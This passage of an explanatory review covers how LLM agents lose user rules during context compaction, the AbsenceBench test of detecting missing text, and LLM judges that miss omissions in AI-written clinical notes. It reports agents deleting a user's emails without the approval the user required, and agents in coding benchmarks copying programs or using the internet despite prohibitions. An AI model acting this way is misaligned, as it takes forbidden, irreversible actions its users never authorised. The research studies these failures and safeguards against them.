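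That average combines very different results. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on fewer but longer histories, kept about 50% of the rules. Its results ranged from 7% on chats to 98% on research tasks, both with the Pi prompt. Three open models kept about 9% on average. The remaining two methods lost practically every rule. One keeps the last five turns of the conversation and the other deletes individual tokens, and neither uses a model to write a summary.

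With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt on the tool-use histories, 36% of rules survived compaction when they appeared in the first message, 57% when they appeared in the middle, and 80% when they appeared in the last message before compaction. Halving the length of the history raised survival from the first message to 59%. Labelling a rule as important raised its retention from 24% to 38%, adding that it applied "for the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and doing both raised it to 37%, so emphasis has limited value. Repeating the rule also helped, but there was little further gain after about 30 repetitions.

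Explicitly telling the summarising model to preserve every standing rule also helped. On chats, retention rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, but both models still dropped more than 60% of the rules.

An agent might happen to comply with a rule it has lost, so Wang's team also measured behaviour:

Effective retention = (*c*<sub>summary</sub> − *c*<sub>no rule</sub>) / (*c*<sub>restated</sub> − *c*<sub>no rule</sub>)

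Each *c* is the share of responses that comply with the rule. The three conditions are a summary of a history that contained the rule, a full history that never contained it, and a summary followed by the rule. An effective retention of 1 means compaction did no harm, and 0 means the rule had no remaining effect. In one test, which covered six of the rules, gpt-oss-120b could write and call tools freely. It complied in 31.8% of responses when given only the summary, 27.8% when the history never contained the rule, and 99.7% when the rule followed the summary. Effective retention was (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8), or about 0.06.

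### Stronger models and repeated compaction

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied more capable models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on tasks that can take hours. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch or train a small language model. The researchers forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed GPT-5.4's average number of compactions per run from 15 to 2.

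Task scores hardly changed for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction when reproducing papers (0.38 against about 0.60) but not when rebuilding programs, and Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to be informative. Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk. After compaction, an agent can reread its files and continue.

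The agents could not recover the rules that way. The program-building task had three rules, which appeared only in the first message: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

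The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, and a rule missing from one summary can't easily return in the next. If every later summary had kept each surviving rule with the same probability, only 3% would have remained after ten compactions (0.69<sup>10</sup>), but about 36% did. A rule that survives the first summary therefore seems more likely to survive the next. Part of this increase in survival may also reflect which models reached the later compactions, since Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the GPT models and lost the fewest rules.

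| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction, and then judged whether the next summary preserved them. Overall, 81% survived, but the losses were uneven:

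| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

Yue's instruction would count as a process instruction. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but feature requirements still survived best.

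### Why rules might go first

Salle's team suggests that a model writing a summary selects the information it needs to continue the task, such as which features remain to be built. It can leave out the user's wish to review each phase because it can continue without that information, though not correctly. On this view, the summaries reflect an observed salience that is higher for information about progress than for information about permission.

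The pattern in the coding sessions fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it. Repetition could also explain the difference. Developers and agents discuss a feature many times while building it, whereas a user may say "don't touch that file" only once. In Wang's experiments, repeated rules survived better. The scoring may also favour features. A constraint counted as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, and a list of completed work will imply many feature requirements without restating them. A better test would be to mention a feature and a prohibition equally often, at similar points in the same session, and compare how often each survives.

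### Whether lost rules lead to violations

The program-building runs give mixed evidence on whether agents break rules because a summary dropped them. Salle and colleagues state in their main results that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when it started. Their more detailed analysis supports this for Claude Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. The analysis doesn't support it for GPT-5.4, which did so in only 1 of 11, or GPT-5.3-Codex, which did so in none of 10. In most of those two models' violating runs, the first violation followed a summary that had dropped the relevant rule.

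Even that timing doesn't establish a cause, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules at nearly every compaction. The researchers therefore compared what happened between one compaction and the next, leaving out runs that had broken a rule before the first one. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the coding sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped rules that became relevant again and 19% of the kept ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

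These results are consistent with the inbox and company-policy experiments, where losing a rule had a large effect. Chen followed every compaction with a request that would break the rule, and at every step the agent in the reconstructed inbox was handling emails it might delete. In the coding sessions, by contrast, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. The risk from losing a rule depends on how soon the agent reaches a decision the rule covers.

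### Reconciling 17% with 81%

The two studies report very different survival rates, mostly because they tested different things.

| | Wang and colleagues: 17% kept | Salle and colleagues: 81% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Three open models, GPT-5.4-mini and two methods without a written summary | Models running in Claude Code |
| Constraints | 15 rules written by the researchers | 269 constraints from real users, over a third of them features |
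| Position | First message, stated once | Wherever the user stated them |
| Histories | Many joined together from separate conversations | Continuous working sessions |
| Standard for "kept" | The summary states the rule | The summary states or clearly implies it |

Comparing only the most similar parts of each study reduces the gap from 64 percentage points to about 14. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% of the rules in the first study. In the second, the constraints most like Wang's were process instructions and scope exclusions, and about 64% of those survived. The other differences in the table could easily account for the remaining gap.

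The choice of model probably matters more than whether the constraints are natural. Wang's team also tested 126 constraints from real software issues, in the working histories of the agents that had resolved those issues, and the open models kept only 21% to 29%. Among the stronger models, retention on the program-building task ranged from 83% per summary for Opus 4.6 to 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither 17% nor 81% is a good prediction for an agent whose summarising model nobody has tested. Models released since then may keep more.

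### Prohibitions in long conversations without compaction

A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the history. In the free-writing test above, gpt-oss-120b complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and the rule in the first message. It complied 99.7% of the time, its best result, when the history was compacted to a short summary with the rule restated at the end.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether prohibitions are especially vulnerable. In a scripted debugging session, each model read eight formatting rules near the start. Three were requirements ("commission constraints"), such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions ("omission constraints"), such as not using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident.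 The table shows how often the report contained no bullet points, based on 28 to 30 trials per figure.

| Turn | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Mistral and Qwen included the incident number every time, at every length. Someone monitoring that requirement would have concluded that the models were still following their instructions.

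However, this evidence is too narrow to support the general claim that prohibitions decay. Most of the decline comes from the bullet-point rule, which may have been unusually hard to follow because a request for a detailed incident report invites bullet points. Mistral also began to ignore a ban on code blocks, but compliance with the other three prohibitions mostly stayed above 90% in all four models. Compliance with one requirement was also poor, as Qwen ended its reports with a compulsory marker less than half the time. Gemma followed every rule throughout.

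Gamage attributes the decline to attention, because the rules compete with more text as the conversation grows, but acknowledges that models may instead be imitating their own earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number is an example of how to comply, but a reply without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the ban. Once a reply includes a bullet point, it becomes an example of the wrong behaviour. Replacing the earlier replies with ones that follow every rule and repeating the final request would help separate the two explanations. It is also untested whether more serious prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing a password, weaken in the same way.

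### Keeping rules outside the summary

Since summaries lose rules, one remedy is to store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing rule into a list. The scaffold added this list after the summary at every compaction, so the summary no longer had to fit both the rules and the agent's progress. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules in the three kinds of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading the messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

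The small model's task was easier than a summarising model's. Like the second reader of Shin's nodule reports, it was given a direct question, and it processed one user message at a time instead of 100,000 tokens.

The method might still have missed Yue's instruction. Its prompt tells the model to extract a rule only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to discard uncertain cases and instructions for the current task. The model could take "Don't action until I tell you to" as an instruction for the current task. The list also missed rules about actions most often, at 12%. Wang's team doesn't report running the list in the reconstructed inbox, which would have been an easy way to check. A list like this also needs a reliable way to remove rules, since Yue would eventually have approved some deletions.

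A simpler option for rules that a developer knows in advance is to put them in text that compaction leaves unchanged. In Chen's tests, violations did not increase after compaction when the policies were in the system message, which the scaffold preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same policies were given as user instructions, and by 45 when they were entries in the agent's memory. Copying the policies back into the history after each compaction also reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens. The memory result is relevant to OpenClaw's promise to Yue, because a rule saved to memory helps only if the scaffold loads it again after compaction.

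Saving a full copy of the old history to a file is less promising. Salle's team tried this and told the agent where to find the copy, but task scores didn't improve. The team didn't report whether saving the copy preserved more rules. An agent whose summary omits a rule has no particular reason to search the file for it.

None of these methods guarantees that a model will follow a rule it has been given, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule showed. In the reconstructed inbox, the delete tool ran every call without checking for approval. A tool that blocked deletion until the user had approved a list of messages would have prevented the unauthorised deletions in all 30 sessions, whatever the summary left out. This works because software can recognise a deletion. A rule such as "check the original source before you rely on a figure" would be much harder to enforce this way, so such rules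 still depend on what the model attends to.

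## AbsenceBench and the detection of missing text

An agent that kept its old history could in principle compare it with the new summary and notice that a rule was missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can make the simplest comparison of this kind. A model receives a complete document and a copy with some parts removed, and has to name the missing parts. The copy is otherwise identical, so every item has one correct answer.

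### The task

The original document is a list of *n* elements, such as the lines of a poem:

*D*<sub>orig</sub> = {*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}

AbsenceBench removes a share *p* of the elements in a document. The model sees the original and the modified version and must list exactly the elements that were removed. With *p* set to 0.1, a 200-line poem loses about 20 lines. The 4,302 items average 5,000 tokens, counting both versions, so they fit easily in every tested model's context window.

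There are three kinds of material:

- Poems from the Project Gutenberg archive, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines.
- Sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order.
- Code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Each document lists the lines that a programmer added or deleted.

In one item, the original begins 117, 121, 125, 129, 133 and the copy begins 117, 125, 129, 133, so the answer should include 121. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation, and the model has to name the numbers the student missed.

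### The F1 score

AbsenceBench scores answers by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose 10 lines are missing from a 100-line poem, and a model identifies 12 lines as missing, 9 of them correctly. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 = 0.82, or 82 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Recall alone would be easy to inflate. A model that repeated the whole poem would include all 10 missing lines and get 100% recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 score only 18%.

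### Results from 2025

The researchers tested 14 models. They ran two of these both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows F1 scores for six of the 14 models.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
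| o3-mini, with reasoning | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

On code changes, no model scored above 40, and GPT-4o almost matched the best model, though it was far behind on poems and numbers. Mixtral would have scored higher on the poems if it had repeated every line.

Reasoning helped only modestly, adding 7.6 points to Gemini's average score and 2.7 to Claude's, and it used about 8,000 extra tokens per answer. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were copying out the whole text, perhaps several times, to find the gaps.

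Models did much better at finding added text than missing text. The researchers inserted lines related to Harry Potter into poems and code changes, at the same rate as they had earlier removed lines, and asked three models to find the added lines. All three scored about 99.5 on poems, compared with 30.2 to 73.5 for missing lines. On code changes, they scored 86.2 to 97.1, compared with 29.0 to 35.7 for missing lines.

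This comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompt described the extra lines as being about Harry Potter. A model could find a line about Hogwarts in a Victorian poem without looking at the original. A fairer test would insert lines from another poem by the same author and give no hint about the topic.

The researchers also varied the share of missing lines from zero to a half, and found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since repeating the whole document gives an F1 of 18 when a tenth of it is missing and 67 when half is. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy cutting also makes the task easier because it produces long gaps, and a model that has found the start of one can keep copying from the original until the two versions match again. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), a benchmark with a similar task based on missing sentences,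 also describes scattered single deletions as hard and large continuous gaps as easy. A single clause missing from a contract would therefore be among the hardest omissions to detect.

### Where performance stands in 2026

No one seems to have published AbsenceBench scores for a model released in 2026. In June 2026 the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with a score of 71.2.

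The newest direct result is for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project on making AI evaluations reproducible, rebuilt the benchmark's code twice, once directly from the paper and once from a structured description of it. Claude scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers with both versions. On code changes, it scored 44.7 with the first version and 23.4 with the second, so its averages were 81.1 and 74.0.

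Current frontier models can therefore probably find missing lines in poems and missing numbers almost every time, but their performance on code changes is unknown. The same model's score nearly doubled from one version of the test to the other, so details such as how the program reads a model's answer may matter as much as the model. An earlier run of the rebuilt tests also produced much lower scores. Across all three kinds of material combined, F1 later rose from 71.3 to 96.1 for one version and from 58.6 to 91.6 for the other.

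### Attention and gaps

Fu and colleagues propose that missing text is hard to find because of how attention works. A model computes each matching score by multiplying two lists of numbers: a query from the token it is updating and a key from a token it can draw on. Only tokens that are present have keys. In the example above, the copy has keys for 117, 125, 129 and 133, but none for 121. A query for the gap has no key to match, so attention goes to the numbers that are there. An inserted line is easier to find because its tokens have keys.

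One objection is that 121 has a key in the original, which the model can also see. A model could take each element of the original and look for its counterpart in the copy. When there is none, attention returns a blend of poor matches, and later layers could learn to treat such a blend as a sign that something is missing. This is more work than finding a match, but the attention mechanism doesn't rule it out. Fu and colleagues call the problem a "fundamental limitation" of transformers, which is hard to reconcile with Claude Sonnet 4's scores on poems and numbers.

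The order of the two documents could also explain some of the difficulty, since a model usually processes each token using only the tokens before it. Both prompt layouts that Fu and colleagues tried put the original first, so when a model processes 121 there, it hasn't yet reached the copy and can't tell that 121 will be missing. An inserted line appears in the second document, where the model can look back and find no match for it. Giving the models the shortened copy first would test this explanation. The missing lines would then appear in the second document with no match in the first, as inserted lines do now, and scores should rise sharply if the explanation is right.

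### Marking the gaps

To test their explanation, Fu and colleagues put a placeholder in the copy wherever they had removed something. One version used the words "missing line" and the other used ten underscores. The table shows the average F1 scores.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
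| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The largest gain was on code changes, where the words "missing line" raised Claude's score from 35.7 to 64.9. The scoring method was the same, so it can't be the only reason for the low scores on code.

The result is what one would expect if attention needs a token to match, though Fu and colleagues claim only that the lack of one is "at least one aspect" of the problem. But a placeholder also shows the model where each gap is and how many elements are missing, which is a large part of the answer. The model then only has to find the line before the placeholder in the original and copy out what comes next. People would also do better with the gaps marked, but that wouldn't show that they had been unable to attend to the gaps before.

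The copy already had a line break at each gap, such as the one between 117 and 125, so having just any token there doesn't seem to be enough. The placeholder probably helps mainly because it indicates that something is missing.

Even with placeholders, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4 on poems, about half its score for inserted lines. It must have had other difficulties, such as keeping its place in a long text or copying lines exactly. Its training data may also have included too few examples of people listing what a text lacks. Researchers could fine-tune an ordinary transformer on documents with random deletions and test it on new ones. If it found nearly all the missing parts, the architecture could not be the main obstacle.

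Whatever the explanation, placeholders cannot serve as a remedy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, points out that anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the gap.

### Using a file-comparison program

A language model may be the wrong tool for finding missing text. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve every AbsenceBench task. The program compares the two documents one element at a time and moves forward in both when the elements match. When they differ, it records the element from the original as missing and moves forward only in the original. In the example, it matches 117 with 117, compares 121 with 125, records 121 as missing, and then matches 125 with 125. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the documents.

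Many agents can run programs, and one that used a program to compare the two versions of a text would score 100. The AbsenceBench models had no such tool, so their scores are a poor guide to how an agent with one would perform, provided the agent uses it instead of judging by reading both versions.

File comparison works when both versions exist and the surviving text has kept its wording. If a supplier returns a contract with the liability clause deleted, comparing it with the previous draft will show the deletion, even if a model would have considered it unimportant. Standard tools also handle additions and rewording. *Metag* (2026), a dataset about peer review, uses the comparison method in Git, a program that tracks file versions, to list every insertion, deletion and replacement between a submitted paper and its revision.

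Real documents need preparation before software can compare them. Metag's software has to extract the text from PDF files. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (2026) deals with requirements documents for cars, whose section numbers and titles can change between versions. It therefore matches each section of the new version with the most relevant content in the old one, instead of comparing the two files in a single pass.

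*WordInferBench* (2026) shows how much an agent can miss when it compares documents by eye instead of with a program. It gave GPT-5.5 screenshots of two versions of a Word document and a checklist of 81 formatting features, and asked which ones differed. Across 280 pairs of documents, the model found only about a third of the changes. It usually noticed colour and bold type but often overlooked line spacing and fonts. The correct answers came from a program that read the formatting directly from the files. The test covers formatting, not missing text, but an agent could read the files in the same way.

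Even with a complete list of changes, someone still has to decide which ones matter. If the supplier's draft has 300 edits, mostly to punctuation, an agent that reports the ten it considers most important could still leave out the deleted clause.

#### Summaries and documents with no complete version

Comparison programs fail on summaries because a summary rewords nearly everything. In the earlier example, a drug trial was summarised as "In 600 adults with type 2 diabetes, the new drug lowered blood sugar." No sentence of the report appears word for word in the summary, so the program would list the entire report as deleted. It would not distinguish the side effects, which the summary omits, from the number of participants, which it includes.

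A summary has to be compared with its source by meaning. Trienes and colleagues split a document into claims and had a model check whether the summary supported each one. This method again risks errors by the model. It also produces a long list of missing claims, most of which were rightly left out, since a summary is supposed to omit things. AbsenceBench avoids this problem by treating every missing line as equally important.

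Sometimes a model must find omissions without a complete version to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this case with lists of all acceptable answers to a question, such as synonyms of a word. Models reviewed lists with two answers missing and recovered the missing answers only 10–15% of the time. They readily suggested additions, proposing about 1.1 on average even for lists that were already complete. One reviewing model detected wrongly included answers at a rate well above its false alarm rate (the share of sound items that a checker wrongly flags), but it detected omissions at a rate indistinguishable from its false alarm rate. More capable models proposed additions more readily but were no better at finding the missing answers.

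Synonyms are a difficult test because people can disagree about which words belong on the list. But the models also proposed additions to 64% of complete lists whose contents followed from an algorithm, leaving no room for disagreement. Readers can spot a gap in some documents without a second version, such as when clause 7 of a contract is followed by clause 9. A report on the risks in 200 contracts has no such numbering, and nobody has a full list of the risks to compare it with.

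## AI-written clinical notes and the AI judges that check them

A clinical note summarizes a consultation, so a file-comparison program can't check it against the transcript. The main safeguard is the clinician who signs the note. Some developers also use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

Fox, Markham and colleagues released two studies in August 2026. *One note in three* counts the errors in notes from three commercial products, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests whether judges can find omissions. The lead author of both, the physician Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and the team designed one of the checking methods that the second study recommends.

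### From consultation to note

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model then picks out what is clinically relevant and writes it up under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, points out that a transcript only has to match what people said, while writing the note requires judgment about what can safely be left out. The scribe makes this salience judgment before the clinician sees the draft.

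A patient with a sore knee might mention a penicillin allergy that the AI scribe leaves out of the note. This does no harm that day, because the doctor heard it. But a month later, a colleague who finds no allergy in the record might prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Omitting an examination finding can do similar damage. Pain when a doctor presses below the right ribs as the patient breathes in (a positive Murphy's sign) suggests an inflamed gallbladder, and a doctor who reads a note without it may diagnose indigestion instead.

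Fox and colleagues found real examples of the allergy problem. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the patient's answer was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The line between omission and commission isn't always clear. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test of scribes that use video as well as sound, describes a note that listed a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers counted this as a commission, although it keeps the allergy from the next doctor just as an omission would.

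*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to catch. To notice one, the clinician has to remember the missing detail, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Clinicians also vary in how much they edit the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians who used an AI scribe in real clinics for two months in 2024. Of the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left 14.9% unchanged, though some of those may have needed no changes.

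### Published omission rates

Published omission rates range from under 1% to 86%, mostly because the studies divide omissions by different totals. For example, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 AI-written notes of mock consultations and found that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. That is 3.8 omissions per note, and 90% of all errors, because the doctors found only 191 sentences with invented content. Of the omissions, 286 could change a diagnosis or treatment, or about 0.6 per note.

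Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, used a different measure and compared AI-written notes with clinicians' notes. The table shows the main figures side by side.

| Study | Material | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 notes from two products | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three products | 23.1% of errors; in 15.4% of notes |
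| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits | In 18% of notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from mock consultations | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Latif and colleagues | Notes from eight AI systems | 8.5% to 24.0%, against clinicians' notes |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | 2,160 items from medication histories | 0.5% of items |

The measured error rate depends as much on the standard for what counts as an error as on the denominator. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 search every note for errors, which produced 5,898 candidates after a filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates, in 31.3% of the notes. To measure the effect of this strictness, the researchers had Claude review 1,295 of the original candidates, from 115 notes, again under a lenient instruction to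 keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Claude accepted 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction, and the share of these notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

A strict standard also removes a larger share of omissions than of other errors. The reviewing models accepted 24.6% of the candidate inventions but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can check an invented fact against the transcript, but an omission is an error only if the fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer can nearly always argue that it didn't. If omissions had been accepted at the same rate as inventions, they would have been the largest class of error. This difference in acceptance rates probably explains much of the gap between the 23.1% in this study and the 54% to 86% in audits by human reviewers.

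The two figures given as percentages of notes, 15.4% and 18%, are close, but that may be partly luck. Taylor's physicians judged their own notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they probably missed some omissions. Fox's models had the full transcript but applied a much stricter standard.

None of these figures shows that AI scribes omit more than doctors do. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged at least one error and four omissions. That omission count is close to their own 3.8, though the two studies may have counted differently.

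### Measured risk and documented injury

The physicians in Taylor's study rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it might cause if nobody corrected it. Seven of the 356 drafts (2%) had an omission that scored 4 or 5. One left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. With other kinds of error included, 19 drafts (5.3%) carried a risk of serious harm.

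These are estimates of risk in drafts. The physicians who gave the ratings had already noticed the errors and could fix them. An omission would injure a patient only if it survived review and a later clinician relied on the note and made a worse decision as a result. None of the audits in the table followed patients to see how often this happens, and most used simulated consultations. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, a 2026 article, lists the effect of such errors on patients' health among the questions that still need research. The audits therefore can't show how many people omissions have injured, and the lack of cases in them is not evidence that nobody has been hurt.

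### Building notes with a known omission

To test a judge, researchers need to know exactly what is missing from each note. Public collections pair transcripts with reference notes by clinicians, so researchers can count anything in the reference note that the scribe left out as an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* first checked whether the reference notes were good enough for this. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one, and missing facts were the most common kind. In one note, the clinician's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

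If a reference note omits a patient's allergy, a judge that correctly reports the same omission in the scribe's note is marked wrong, and a scribe that includes the allergy appears to have invented it. Latif and colleagues saw the second problem in practice, as 92% of the content that seemed to be "added" relative to clinicians' notes was in the transcript. The finding that all 98 notes had discrepancies needs some caution, because a single model applied a strict rule and the British notes are brief by design. But even if half of the discrepancies were spurious, the notes would be too incomplete to serve as an answer key.

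The researchers therefore built the answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model lists the facts that a complete note should contain. It sees only the transcript, and it must support each fact with a quotation.
2. Three further checks ask whether the transcript supports each fact, whether the fact matters clinically, and whether anything came from outside the transcript. The researchers discard a fact sheet if serious problems remain after one revision.
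3. A model corrects the reference note until it agrees with the fact sheet. The result is the "clean" note.
4. A model removes one fact from a copy of the clean note, or adds or alters one statement. Other models check the edit.

Step 4 was difficult because clinical notes often repeat facts. Of 1,791 facts in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed the check, usually because the fact was still there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. They therefore also built partial omissions, which remove the main statement of a fact but leave a fragment or a full restatement elsewhere. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and a commission in 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs.

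Models did nearly all of this work. No clinician from outside the team has confirmed that the 298 omissions are documentation failures rather than facts a sensible doctor might also have left out.

### Scoring the judges by pairs

Paired discrimination measures how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

*D* = (*W* + ½*T*) / *N*

*W* is the number of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower, *T* is the number of ties, and *N* is the total number of pairs. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. One judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

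The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only accuracy or also completeness, gives a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and answers once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. An invented drug appears in the note, but a missing allergy leaves no text there for the judge's attention mechanism to match, as in AbsenceBench.

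Even 0.63 overstates how well the judges would perform in a clinic, where nobody has a clean version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the design with the best paired result flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

All eight designs used one GPT-family model, with reasoning switched off and answers kept short to keep costs realistic. The researchers repeated two of the designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so the gap isn't unique to one model. But Gemini was much more useful on single notes. When asked once for a score that covered completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement.

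### Remedies that failed

The obvious first remedy is to tell the judge to look for omissions. For the yes-or-no judge that answered once, adding completeness to the instruction raised detection of omissions from 9.6% to 40.3%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%. The judge had mostly become more likely to flag any note. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates to about 5%. Combining eight answers helped only slightly.

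The team also edited the judge that Composo uses in its own products, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve detection, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised detection to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms. This was the only wording change that clearly helped, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% the researchers considered tolerable.

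They then used an optimiser called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. It tries a prompt on examples, revises it using an account of what went wrong, and keeps the revision if it scores better. One revised prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 new ones.

Letting the judge reason at length was more effective, raising one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Results on commissions also improved, so the gap between the two remained.

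### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The researchers succeeded by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" They found two ways to do this.

The pipeline first uses a model to extract about 39 facts from the transcript, without access to the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A checker then looks for each fact in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

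The other method is a single prompt, which GEPA produced in an early search. It instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one. The judge could not do this with reasoning switched off, so the prompt looked like another failure. When the researchers ran it with a large reasoning budget, it worked. The judge gave nearly every clean note 10 out of 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

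Giving the judge a list of facts explains only part of the gain. On the 47 held-out consultations, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions, and 0.63 when it received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.79. Averaging the verdicts also loses information, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three points. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

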